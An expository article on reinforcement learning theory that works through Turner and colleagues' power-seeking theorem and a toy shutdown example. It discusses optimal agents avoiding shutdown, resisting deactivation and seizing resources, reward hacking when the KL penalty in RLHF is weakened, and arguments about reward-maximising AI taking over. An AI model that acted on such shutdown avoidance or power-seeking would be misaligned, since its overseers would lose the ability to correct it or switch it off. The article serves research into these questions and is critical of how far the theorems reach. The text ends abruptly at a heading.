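# Deep reinforcement learning practice and the tabular theory behind AI safety theorems

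## Reinforcement learning as engineers practise it and as safety theorems assume it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and simulated robots this way, and they now use the same methods to turn large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into useful assistants. Researchers in AI safety, who study how AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it, use the mathematics of reinforcement learning to prove theorems about what an ideal agent would do, such as whether it would let people switch it off.

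Engineers and safety theorists both talk about agents, policies and rewards, but they mean different things by them. The engineer's agent is a neural network that training has improved until the time or money ran out. The agent in a typical safety theorem plays a small game perfectly, and the complete rules of the game fit on a page. People disagree about whether engineers can learn anything from a proof about the perfect player, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing about both kinds of agent.

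### The textbook picture

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Szepesvári's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* define it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards, and a discount factor. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance of reaching each next state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

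A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example that at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. For tasks that never end, theorists sometimes instead use the long-run average reward per step, which is unaffected by anything that happens only briefly.

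The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state at once. It isn't obvious that such a thing exists, since the best policy from one starting point might do badly from another. For finite MDPs, though, Szepesvári proves that it does exist, that it needs no memory of the past, and that the optimal values $v^*$ satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

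$$v^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*(s') \,\Big]$$

In this equation, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now, plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Anyone who knows $v^*$ can get an optimal policy by picking an action that attains the maximum in each state. When the dynamics are known, $v^*$ is easy to compute. One can start with any guess, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ about 44 passes are enough to reduce it a hundredfold.

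### The shutdown example

Five states are enough for a toy model of the shutdown question. From START, the agent goes to OFF, which stands for shutdown, or to HUB. From HUB, it goes to A or B, which stand for two different activities. Once the agent reaches OFF, A or B, it stays there forever.

Let the agent receive nothing in START, HUB and B, a reward of 1 per step in OFF, and 2 per step in A, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A state that the agent never leaves and that pays $r$ per step is worth $r + 0.9r + 0.81r + \cdots = 10r$. So OFF is worth 10, A is worth 20 and B is worth 0. The Bellman equation then works backwards:

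$$v^*(\text{HUB}) = 0 + 0.9 \times \max(20, 0) = 18$$

$$v^*(\text{START}) = 0 + 0.9 \times \max(10, 18) = 16.2$$

The optimal policy goes from START to HUB and from HUB to A. It avoids shutdown.

This example is small enough to check the answer by listing every policy that picks a single action in each state. From START, going to OFF yields 9, going through HUB to A yields 16.2, and going through HUB to B yields 0. Listing policies soon becomes impractical in larger problems because their number grows exponentially with the number of states, which is why the Bellman equation matters.

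The discount factor also affects the choice. OFF gives reward one step earlier than A, so an impatient enough agent prefers it. The value of OFF is $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the value of HUB is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so HUB is better exactly when $\gamma$ exceeds one half. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the optimal agent shuts itself down. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it also does so if the rewards of OFF and A are swapped. The calculation doesn't include survival as a goal, and the agent avoids OFF when a higher reward elsewhere makes up for the delay.

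### What the engineer does instead

The engineer's policy $\pi_\theta$ is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The engineer runs the policy for a batch of episodes (runs from start to finish), records what happened, and changes the parameters slightly to make actions that led to good results more likely, without solving the Bellman equation. Methods that work this way are called policy gradient methods.

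Training aims to increase the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy might produce. Its gradient, the direction in which to move $\theta$, can be estimated from sampled episodes, even though changing $\theta$ changes which episodes occur. Lambert derives the estimate in *Lecture 3* of a course on training language models. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected return can be written as an average over episodes. The logarithm of an episode's probability is the sum of a part from the policy's choices and a part from the environment's dynamics. The dynamics do not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of their part is zero. An engineer can therefore improve a policy without knowing how the environment works, as long as the policy can be run in it.

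In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give as the most common one, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; \hat A_t \,\big]$$

The hat on $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average over a finite batch of samples. $\hat A_t$ estimates the advantage of action $a_t$, which is the expected return after taking that action in the current state minus the expected return from that state under the current policy. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the state's expected return considerably reduces noise in the gradient without changing it on average.

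The shutdown example shows how this differs from solving for the optimum. Suppose that an untrained policy chooses between its two actions with equal probability at both START and HUB, with rewards as before and $\gamma = 0.9$. Under this policy HUB is worth only $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, because the agent goes to B half the time, while OFF is worth 10. The advantage of heading for HUB is therefore slightly negative ($-0.45$), and the first updates at START make shutdown *more* likely. At HUB, A has an advantage of $+9$, so training makes A more likely. Once the policy picks A with probability above $5/9$, HUB is worth more than OFF and the updates at START reverse. With exact averages, training recovers quickly. But a run that ended before the reversal, or that had almost stopped visiting HUB by then, would leave a policy that shuts itself down in an environment where the optimal policy does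 not.

Plain policy gradients have a practical weakness: too large a step on one batch of data can wreck the policy. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the remedy that Schulman and colleagues proposed. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the sampled action under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

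where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take an action that had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.6 improves the objective, and raising it further earns nothing. If the probability has instead moved the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the correction goes through in full. The algorithm alternates between collecting a batch with the current policy and taking several rounds of gradient steps on it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. Removing the clip gave $-0.39$, mostly because on one task the updates left the policy far worse than random.

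To apply this to a chatbot, someone has to supply a reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used human judgement, in what became the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hired labellers wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to score answers so that the gap between two scores gives the odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. Finally PPO trained the language model against those scores. Each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score. The objective, leaving aside an optional term that keeps up the model's general language skills, is

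$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \hat r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\hat r$ the learned reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). It charges the model for moving away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy under strong enough pressure finds answers that score well and read badly.

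Much current training replaces the learned reward with an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces this shift to systems such as DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3. The underlying algorithms stay the same, but engineers often weaken the KL penalty or leave it out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites teams that leave it out.

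### Where the two pictures part

A problem is tabular when it has so few states and actions that every value or choice can have its own entry in a table. The shutdown example needs a table with two real choices. For a language model that works with 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, too many for any table. Function approximation replaces the table with a parameterised function, such as a neural network, that covers all the states with one shared set of parameters. Changing one entry in a table leaves the rest unchanged, but when parameters are shared, an update that improves the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others, including prompts that never came up in training.

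An MDP also assumes that the agent sees the state. Under partial observation, it sees only signals about the state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees a door through its camera, but many places in the maze have a door that looks the same, and each may call for a different action. The formal model is the partially observable MDP (POMDP). In principle, an agent can still act optimally there by tracking the probability of each hidden state given everything it has seen and done, but Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable".

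With a table and known dynamics, computing an optimal policy is routine. Usually nobody knows the dynamics in full, so the agent has to learn from samples, either by building a model of the environment or by improving its policy directly, as policy gradients do. Safety theorems tend to concern which policy is best under given dynamics, and leave out how an agent would find it.

The last contrast is between the optimal policy and the trained policy, which is whatever a real training run produces. Szepesvári calls a policy $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, but engineers seldom know $\varepsilon$ for the policy they have trained. Finite samples and the limits of the network both widen the gap. RLHF also maximises a penalised objective, and the exact maximiser of that objective, which has a closed formula, is generally not the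 policy with the highest reward.

These four contrasts do not always occur together. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that ordinary RLHF has no state transitions in the usual sense, because the prompts come from a dataset and the answer to one does not determine the next. One can also treat each token as an action, so that the state is the text so far and the dynamics consist of adding the new token to the end. Either way, the model sees its whole input and has no unknown dynamics to learn, so single-turn chatbot training is closer to the theorems than most robotics is on two of the four contrasts. That changes once a model works as an agent that browses the web or runs code, because the result of each action depends on a world that the model sees only in part.

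### Theorems about optimal policies

An optimality-based safety theorem is a proved statement about how optimal policies behave, offered as evidence about the safety of AI systems. One can accept the proof but reject the theorem as evidence about safety.

The best-known example is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, when average reward is the measure, to avoid shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a more hopeful result for a robot that can act at once or defer to a person who may switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, and the person is somewhat rational, the robot's best move is to leave the switch working. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes that setting so that the person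 sends the robot information about their preferences. The robot then never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but with a less rational person it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Turner and colleagues' theorem covers optimal policies in finite MDPs. They acknowledge that most real tasks are partially observable and that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expect their main conclusions to carry over, and they note that reinforcement learning researchers aim to bring learned policies closer to the optimum.

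## A power-seeking theorem worked through, with the step each assumption supports

Turner and colleagues presented their theorem at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had already argued that a highly intelligent agent would probably seek power whatever its goal, because power helps with almost any goal. Others, including Yann LeCun, thought this argument projected human drives onto machines. Turner and colleagues asked, without assuming any drives, which actions in a given environment are optimal for most of the reward functions that someone could write down. The shutdown example is small enough that we can answer this question by hand.

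### Visit distributions

A policy affects the agent's return only through the states it leads to and the times at which the agent is in them. Turner and colleagues record both in the discounted visit distribution. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$, it is

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbf e_{s_t}\big]$$

where $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state that the agent occupies at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. Each state thus gets one number, a count of visits in which later visits weigh less. The numbers add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this isn't a probability distribution in the usual sense.

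At START the agent has three visit distributions to choose from. At $\gamma = 0.9$ they are:

| Route | START | HUB | OFF | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to OFF | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| through HUB to A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| through HUB to B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

The value of a route is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the reward of its state. With the earlier rewards (1 in OFF, 2 in A, 0 elsewhere), the routes are worth 9, 16.2 and 0, as before. The proof works because the table depends only on the environment and the rewards depend only on the goal, so one can hold the table fixed and vary the rewards.

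### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they write their measure of it in capitals. The POWER of a state is the optimal value that an agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions $R$, with two corrections:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R}\big[\,v^*_R(s)-R(s)\,\big]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

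Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in OFF collects $r_{\text{OFF}}$ forever, so $v^* = r_{\text{OFF}}/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $r_{\text{OFF}}$ and rescaling leaves $r_{\text{OFF}}$, whose average is 1/2. An agent in HUB can pick the better of A and B, and the same calculation leaves $\max(r_A, r_B)$. Both draws fall below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so the larger one averages $\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx = 2/3$. OFF therefore has POWER 1/2 and HUB has POWER 2/3 at every discount factor.

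As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the POWER of START approaches 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, so in that limit the agent loses POWER whichever way it goes. Turner and colleagues therefore define power-seeking by comparison: one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. Going to HUB seeks more POWER than going to OFF.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only reward function gave 1 in OFF and 0 elsewhere, OFF would have POWER 1 and HUB would have POWER 0. A claim about what agents "tend" to do needs a basis that doesn't depend on someone's choice of distribution over reward functions.

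### Counting over an orbit

The solution is to use the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all versions made by shuffling which state gets which reward. If five states have five different rewards, the orbit has $5! = 120$ members.

Now let the agent maximise average reward. It passes through START and HUB once at most, so their rewards make no difference in the long run, and only OFF, A and B matter. Three different rewards, say 0, 1 and 2, can go on those states in six ways:

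| OFF | A | B | Where the average-optimal agent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | OFF |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | OFF |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | B |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | B |

The optimal agent avoids OFF in four of the six cases, and in 80 of the 120 members of the full orbit. Any three different numbers would give the same result as 0, 1 and 2.

Orbits in larger environments are too large to list, so the paper relies on a swap. If a reward function makes OFF strictly best, exchanging the rewards of OFF and A gives a function in the same orbit that makes A strictly best. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so the orbit contains at least as many functions that favour avoiding shutdown as functions that favour shutdown. State B, whose reward the swap leaves unchanged, accounts for the two extra rows in the table.

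In the paper, one option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. (The formal version uses probability distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is a special case.) This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because an even split also qualifies. The majority can be much larger. If HUB led to 99 activities instead of two, and all the rewards were different, the largest would fall on OFF in only one case in a hundred. But the paper's general results guarantee only that at least as many members favour the first option as the second. Turner later said on the podcast AXRP that a newer result gave quantitative bounds.

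### The two general results

The first general result is about keeping options open. Suppose an agent in state $s$ compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, and write down the visit distributions available after each. The main condition is that the list for $a$ contains a copy of the list for $a'$, meaning that some exchange of states in pairs turns every entry on the second list into an entry on the first. Two further conditions keep the comparison clean:

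- If the agent can never return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over bounded reward functions.
- If the only way from $s$ to the states behind either action is to take that action or an equivalent one, then $a$ is optimal at least as often as $a'$, in the orbit sense.

Both conclusions hold at every discount factor. If $a$ allows a further route that is uniquely best for at least one reward function, the reverse claims fail, so the advantage is strict.

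On AXRP, Turner illustrated this with a shopper who can ask a friend for a lift to the grocery store or tell the friend to get lost. Telling the friend to get lost rules out the trips by car and opens no new options, though the shopper can still do most things. Turner called the copy condition "delicate" because one set of futures has to fit exactly inside the other.

The shutdown example fails the condition when $\gamma$ is below 1, because the agent has to pass through HUB to reach A but passes through nothing on the way to OFF. No exchange of states turns one route into the other. The conclusion can also fail. There are 20 ways to assign rewards of −100, 0, 1, 1 and 1 to the five states. At $\gamma = 0.9$, nine of these make OFF strictly better, seven make HUB strictly better, and four are ties. OFF leads because of the assignments that put −100 on HUB, where the penalty for one step through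 HUB outweighs all the reward the agent could later collect in A or B. Adding a waiting state between START and OFF restores the symmetry, and HUB is then better at least as often as OFF in every orbit, at every $\gamma$.

The second result avoids this problem by using average reward, which one bad step does not affect in the long run. The same 20 arrangements then split eight to two in favour of avoiding OFF, with ten ties. The result uses long-run distributions instead of visit distributions. These give the share of time that an agent spends in each state over an endless run. If two sets of long-run distributions are available from the same starting state, the first contains a copy of the second, and neither shares any states with the remaining options worth considering, then ending up in the first set is average-optimal for most reward functions.

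A corollary covers shutdown. If the agent can reach at least two states where it can stay forever, then for most reward functions it is average-optimal to end up somewhere other than any given one of them. If it can reach a third such state, the reverse claim fails. The shutdown example has three such states, OFF, A and B, so both parts of the corollary apply.

The corollary covers only where agents end up, so they might still pass through the state in question. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay there forever, but it may well cross that spot. Shutdown is different because an agent cannot leave OFF, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. A player who dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other endings. Avoiding immediate death is therefore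 average-optimal for most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

This result depends on how the modeler defines the states. The Pac-Man argument relies on each "game over" screen showing the final position, which makes the endings distinct. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked what happens if all games end on the same blank screen, Turner agreed that the result no longer holds. It also fails in the shutdown example if A and B are long projects that both end in OFF, because every policy then has the same average reward and the agent has no reason to delay shutdown.

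The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another leads to a state with POWER 2/3. With uniform random rewards, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3. On AXRP, Turner compared this to a person who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. An upgrade would add the missing place, but it takes time, so most people would skip it and go straight to where they want to be.

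### Where each assumption enters

The theorem assumes finitely many states, full observation, known dynamics and an optimal agent. Each assumption supports a different step of the proof, and removing them one at a time from the shutdown example is the easiest way to see which step depends on which assumption.

**A finite list of states** lets a reward function be written as a list of rewards, so the swap can exchange two entries. The result must be another reward function of the same kind, which is guaranteed if each state has its own freely chosen reward. This can fail for a reward model in RLHF, which scores answers through shared parameters, because there may be no parameter setting that exchanges the scores of two answers and leaves the rest unchanged. Turner raised a similar worry on AXRP about goals built from a limited set of features.

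The result also depends on what counts as a state. The majority against OFF arises because OFF is one entry in the list, while HUB leads to two. Suppose instead that the reward can depend on the full history of the agent's observations and button presses, and that presses are still recorded after shutdown, though they do nothing. Then as many histories follow OFF as follow HUB, so neither has an advantage. Turner reported a general result of this kind for deterministic environments.

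**Full observation** lets a policy depend on the current state alone, which is why the table of visit distributions has three rows. Suppose the agent has two buttons. The left one leads from START to OFF and from HUB to A, and the right one leads from START to HUB and from HUB to B. If START and HUB look the same to the agent, and it has no memory and doesn't randomise, it must press the same button in both. Always pressing left takes it to OFF and always pressing right takes it to B, so it can't reach A. The comparison is then only between OFF and B, and the four-to-two majority becomes three to three. An agent with a memory could tell the two states apart, but its policy would then depend on its history, and the proof as it stands doesn't cover such policies.

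**Known dynamics** determine which rows are in the table. The proof compares the outcomes the agent can reach through one choice with those it can reach through another, so both lists have to be settled before the rewards are permuted. The lists also have to match exactly, and randomness can prevent that. Suppose an agent in HUB that heads for A or B ends up in the other one time in a hundred. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the count is still four to two in favour of HUB. With rewards of 0, 1.99 and 2, it becomes four to two in favour of shutdown, because going through HUB yields at most 1.98 on average when OFF holds 1.99, so OFF wins with the middle reward as well as the highest. In the cases that flip, the two options differ by only 0.01. Turner said on AXRP that he suspected a slightly weaker conclusion would survive when a symmetry almost holds. The paper leaves "almost similar" sets of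 options to future work.

The agent has to know the dynamics too. An appendix to the paper describes a choice between two states, in an environment with an astronomically large number of actions. In the left state, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. In the right state, one action leads to a third ending, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An optimal agent can choose among three endings on the right and only two on the left, so the right state has more POWER. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare endings, which leaves it only one ending on the right. With uniform rewards, the left state is then worth 2/3 to that agent and the right state 1/2. Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER for such cases, which measures what an agent can achieve with the policies it knows.

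The last assumption, **optimality**, turns a comparison of rewards into a prediction of behaviour. The count shows that the largest reward usually lies somewhere other than OFF, but this predicts what an agent will do only if the agent goes where the largest reward is. An agent that picks its first move by tossing a coin shuts itself down half the time under all six orderings. The agent in the policy gradient example did worse for a while, because the first updates pushed it towards OFF even though the optimal route went through HUB.

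Getting from "most reward functions" to "this agent will probably avoid shutdown" requires an assumption outside the proof, that the members of an orbit are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that they may not be, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find the members that do not reward harmful power-seeking. That is plausible for complicated goals, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. In the shutdown example, anyone who wants the agent to switch itself off can put the largest reward on OFF.

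### The authors' own caveats

Turner and colleagues state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They list partial observation, suboptimal policies and irregular randomness as open problems. They expect the key conclusions to carry over anyway, partly because the field aims to bring policies closer to optimal, but nothing in the proof supports that expectation.

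Parts of their discussion also go further than the mathematics. They write that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible, and they conjecture that with $\gamma$ close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. But the shutdown example has no other agents, so nobody tries to stop the agent when it avoids OFF by going to HUB. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether or when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else.

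Turner and colleagues became less confident in the theorem's practical relevance over time. On AXRP, Turner said that the paper alone shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of real-world risk, because it assumes optimality and full observation. After the paper was accepted, they revised it to point out that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from the policies that real training produces. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the argument to many kinds of non-optimal agent, while Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how little such theorems establish about existential risk. Turner gave the harshest verdict in a May 2023 note added to a companion blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems do what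 people intend). Turner objected that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

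## The case for studying optimal policies

Turner and colleagues treat the optimal policy as a reasonable formal version of a "highly intelligent agent". Nobody knows how a future AI system will work inside, but an optimal agent has an exact definition, so researchers can prove theorems about it. Defenders of this approach think the optimum is informative even though they don't usually claim that any real system is optimal.

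### The direction of progress

Reinforcement learning researchers count a new method as progress when it earns more reward, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. If optimal agents avoid shutdown and mediocre ones don't, continued progress should make shutdown avoidance more common. On this view, the good behaviour of current models is weak counterevidence, because the claim is about more capable agents. That is fair, but it also makes the claim hard to test today.

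An appendix by Turner and colleagues traces this kind of progress in the environment with five endings and a huge number of actions. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing acts at random and can expect a reward of 1/2. Once it can reach three of the endings, it can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. When it can reach all five, the average rises to 5/6. The agent's power grows as it learns, but its best route to power switches from left to right, so even in this example the end point of learning is a poor guide to the stages before it.

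The argument doesn't need policies to reach the optimum exactly. Suppose the best action in a state beats some alternative by $\Delta$ in expected return, and a policy takes the alternative with probability $p$. The policy then loses at least $p\Delta$. If it falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon$, it follows that

$$p \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}$$

In the shutdown example, with rewards of 1 in OFF and 2 in A and $\gamma = 0.9$, going to HUB is worth 16.2 and going to OFF is worth 9, so $\Delta = 7.2$. A policy within 0.72 of the optimum therefore shuts itself down at most one time in ten. But if the reward in OFF is 1.79, $\Delta$ falls to 0.09, and a policy that always shuts itself down is still within 0.72 of the optimum. Near-optimal agents have to act like optimal ones only where acting differently would lose enough reward. The power-seeking theorem is about how many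 reward functions favour each option, and it gives no value for $\Delta$.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Turner offered mathematical support for this view in the comments of *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, an AI safety researcher's thread on the Alignment Forum. Turner argued that engineers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy.

Q-learning is the classic example. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, the agent moves the entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a fresh estimate:

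$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Q-learning applies the Bellman optimality equation to one sampled step at a time, so the agent doesn't need to know the dynamics. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that its table of action values converges to the optimal values with probability 1. Their theorem requires a finite MDP, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes $\alpha$ for each entry must also add up to infinity, so that the agent can recover from a bad initial guess, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

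The exploration requirement matters. Suppose an agent runs the shutdown example repeatedly, starting with a table of zeros and always picking the action with the highest entry. If it happens to try OFF first, the entry for OFF soon rises above zero while the entry for HUB stays at zero. The agent then shuts itself down in every later run and never finds out about A.

Policy gradients have a guarantee too, but it is much more recent. It covers the tabular softmax policy, which has a separate parameter $\theta(s,a)$ for every state and action and picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient as

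$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)$$

where $V$ is the expected return, $d(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in $s$, and $A$ is the advantage.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proved that following this gradient makes the value converge to the optimum in every state. This wasn't obvious. The expected return is not concave in the parameters, so training might in principle get stuck below the optimum. A softmax policy also can't pick an action with certainty unless its parameters go to infinity, so training can approach a deterministic optimal policy but never reach it. The proof assumes exact gradients and some chance that an episode starts in each state, including HUB in the shutdown example. The step size must be constant and at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, according to the survey *Global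 Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023). At $\gamma = 0.9$, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that limit is 0.000125.

The 2019 result did not give a convergence rate. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* showed that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the constant depends on the environment and can be enormous. This is because the gradient for a choice in a given state is proportional to how often the policy visits that state. In the shutdown example, an untrained policy that goes to HUB half the time has a gradient of $0.45 \times 0.5 \times 9 = 2.025$ for choosing A there. If the policy goes to HUB only one time in a thousand, the gradient is 500 times smaller.

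Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that training can take exponentially long even with exact gradients, a benign initial policy and starting states that make exploration easy. Adding a suitable regularisation term to the objective avoids the exponential time, but the bound in the survey still contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, which is a trillion at $\gamma = 0.99$.

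Large-scale training breaks most of the conditions:

| Condition | Theorem | Large-scale training |
|---|---|---|
| A separate entry for each state and action | both | A neural network shares parameters between states |
| Endless visits to every state and action | Q-learning | Training ends, and most possible texts never come up |
| Some episodes start in every state | softmax | Prompts come from a limited dataset |
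| Exact gradients | softmax | Engineers estimate gradients from batches |
| Prescribed step sizes | both | Engineers tune step sizes by trial and error |
| The agent sees the state | both | Roughly true for single-turn chat, false for most agents |

Replacing the table with a neural network is probably the most damaging change. A tabular softmax policy can approximate any deterministic policy arbitrarily closely, including an optimal one. *Structure Matters* (2024) notes that a neural network may be unable to do so, and that a convergence proof has to account for the resulting error. PPO also changes the update rule, and a KL penalty changes which policy is optimal. Turner acknowledged in a footnote to the comment that the tabular algorithms have proofs but "no one uses those for real stuff", and was not sure what the results are for function approximation.

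The theorems show that trial-and-error learning can reach the optimum given unlimited time and exploration. Researchers have to measure whether a real training run gets close, because the theorems don't establish this.

### Safety at the optimum

In the same comment, Turner argued that anyone who thinks a proposal is unsafe at the optimum but safe on realistic training paths "should have a strong story for why". Suppose the optimal policy for some reward scheme is dangerous, but every policy trained on it so far has behaved well. The good behaviour then depends on training failing to find the dangerous policy, and researchers are working to make such failures less common.

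In the shutdown example, the first updates pushed the policy towards OFF before the trend reversed. A tester who saw only those updates might have wrongly concluded that the reward scheme produces agents that accept shutdown.

Engineers do sometimes have a strong story. In RLHF the KL penalty deliberately keeps the policy away from the answers that the reward model scores highest. But this gives theorists another optimum to study, because the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

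$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer with probability 0.001, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above every other answer. The optimal policy gives the bad answer about 13% of the time when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1, and about 96% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.5. An engineer who planned to weaken the penalty would want to know this, even if no training run had yet produced the bad answer often.

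The argument has limits. Stopping training early can be a good safeguard if someone makes sure it stays in place. Safety at the optimum is also not enough, because a scheme that has it can still produce a dangerous policy partway through training.

Lauro Langosco and Ajeya Cotra defended a related argument in Ngo's thread in December 2022. Langosco called "the AI just maximizes reward" a useful simplifying assumption, arguing that if an AI that maximises reward would take over, then an AI that maximises something merely correlated with reward would leave people with even less control. Cotra agreed, and said reward maximisation was both plausible (with a probability of roughly 50%) and the best case for an AI that acts strategically at all. Ngo strongly disagreed that it was the best case, since a policy might learn human values. Ngo's objection shows that the argument is not a proof, but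 the argument still supports the weaker conclusion that developers who hope their system has learned something better than reward maximisation need evidence that it has.

### What a small model can refute

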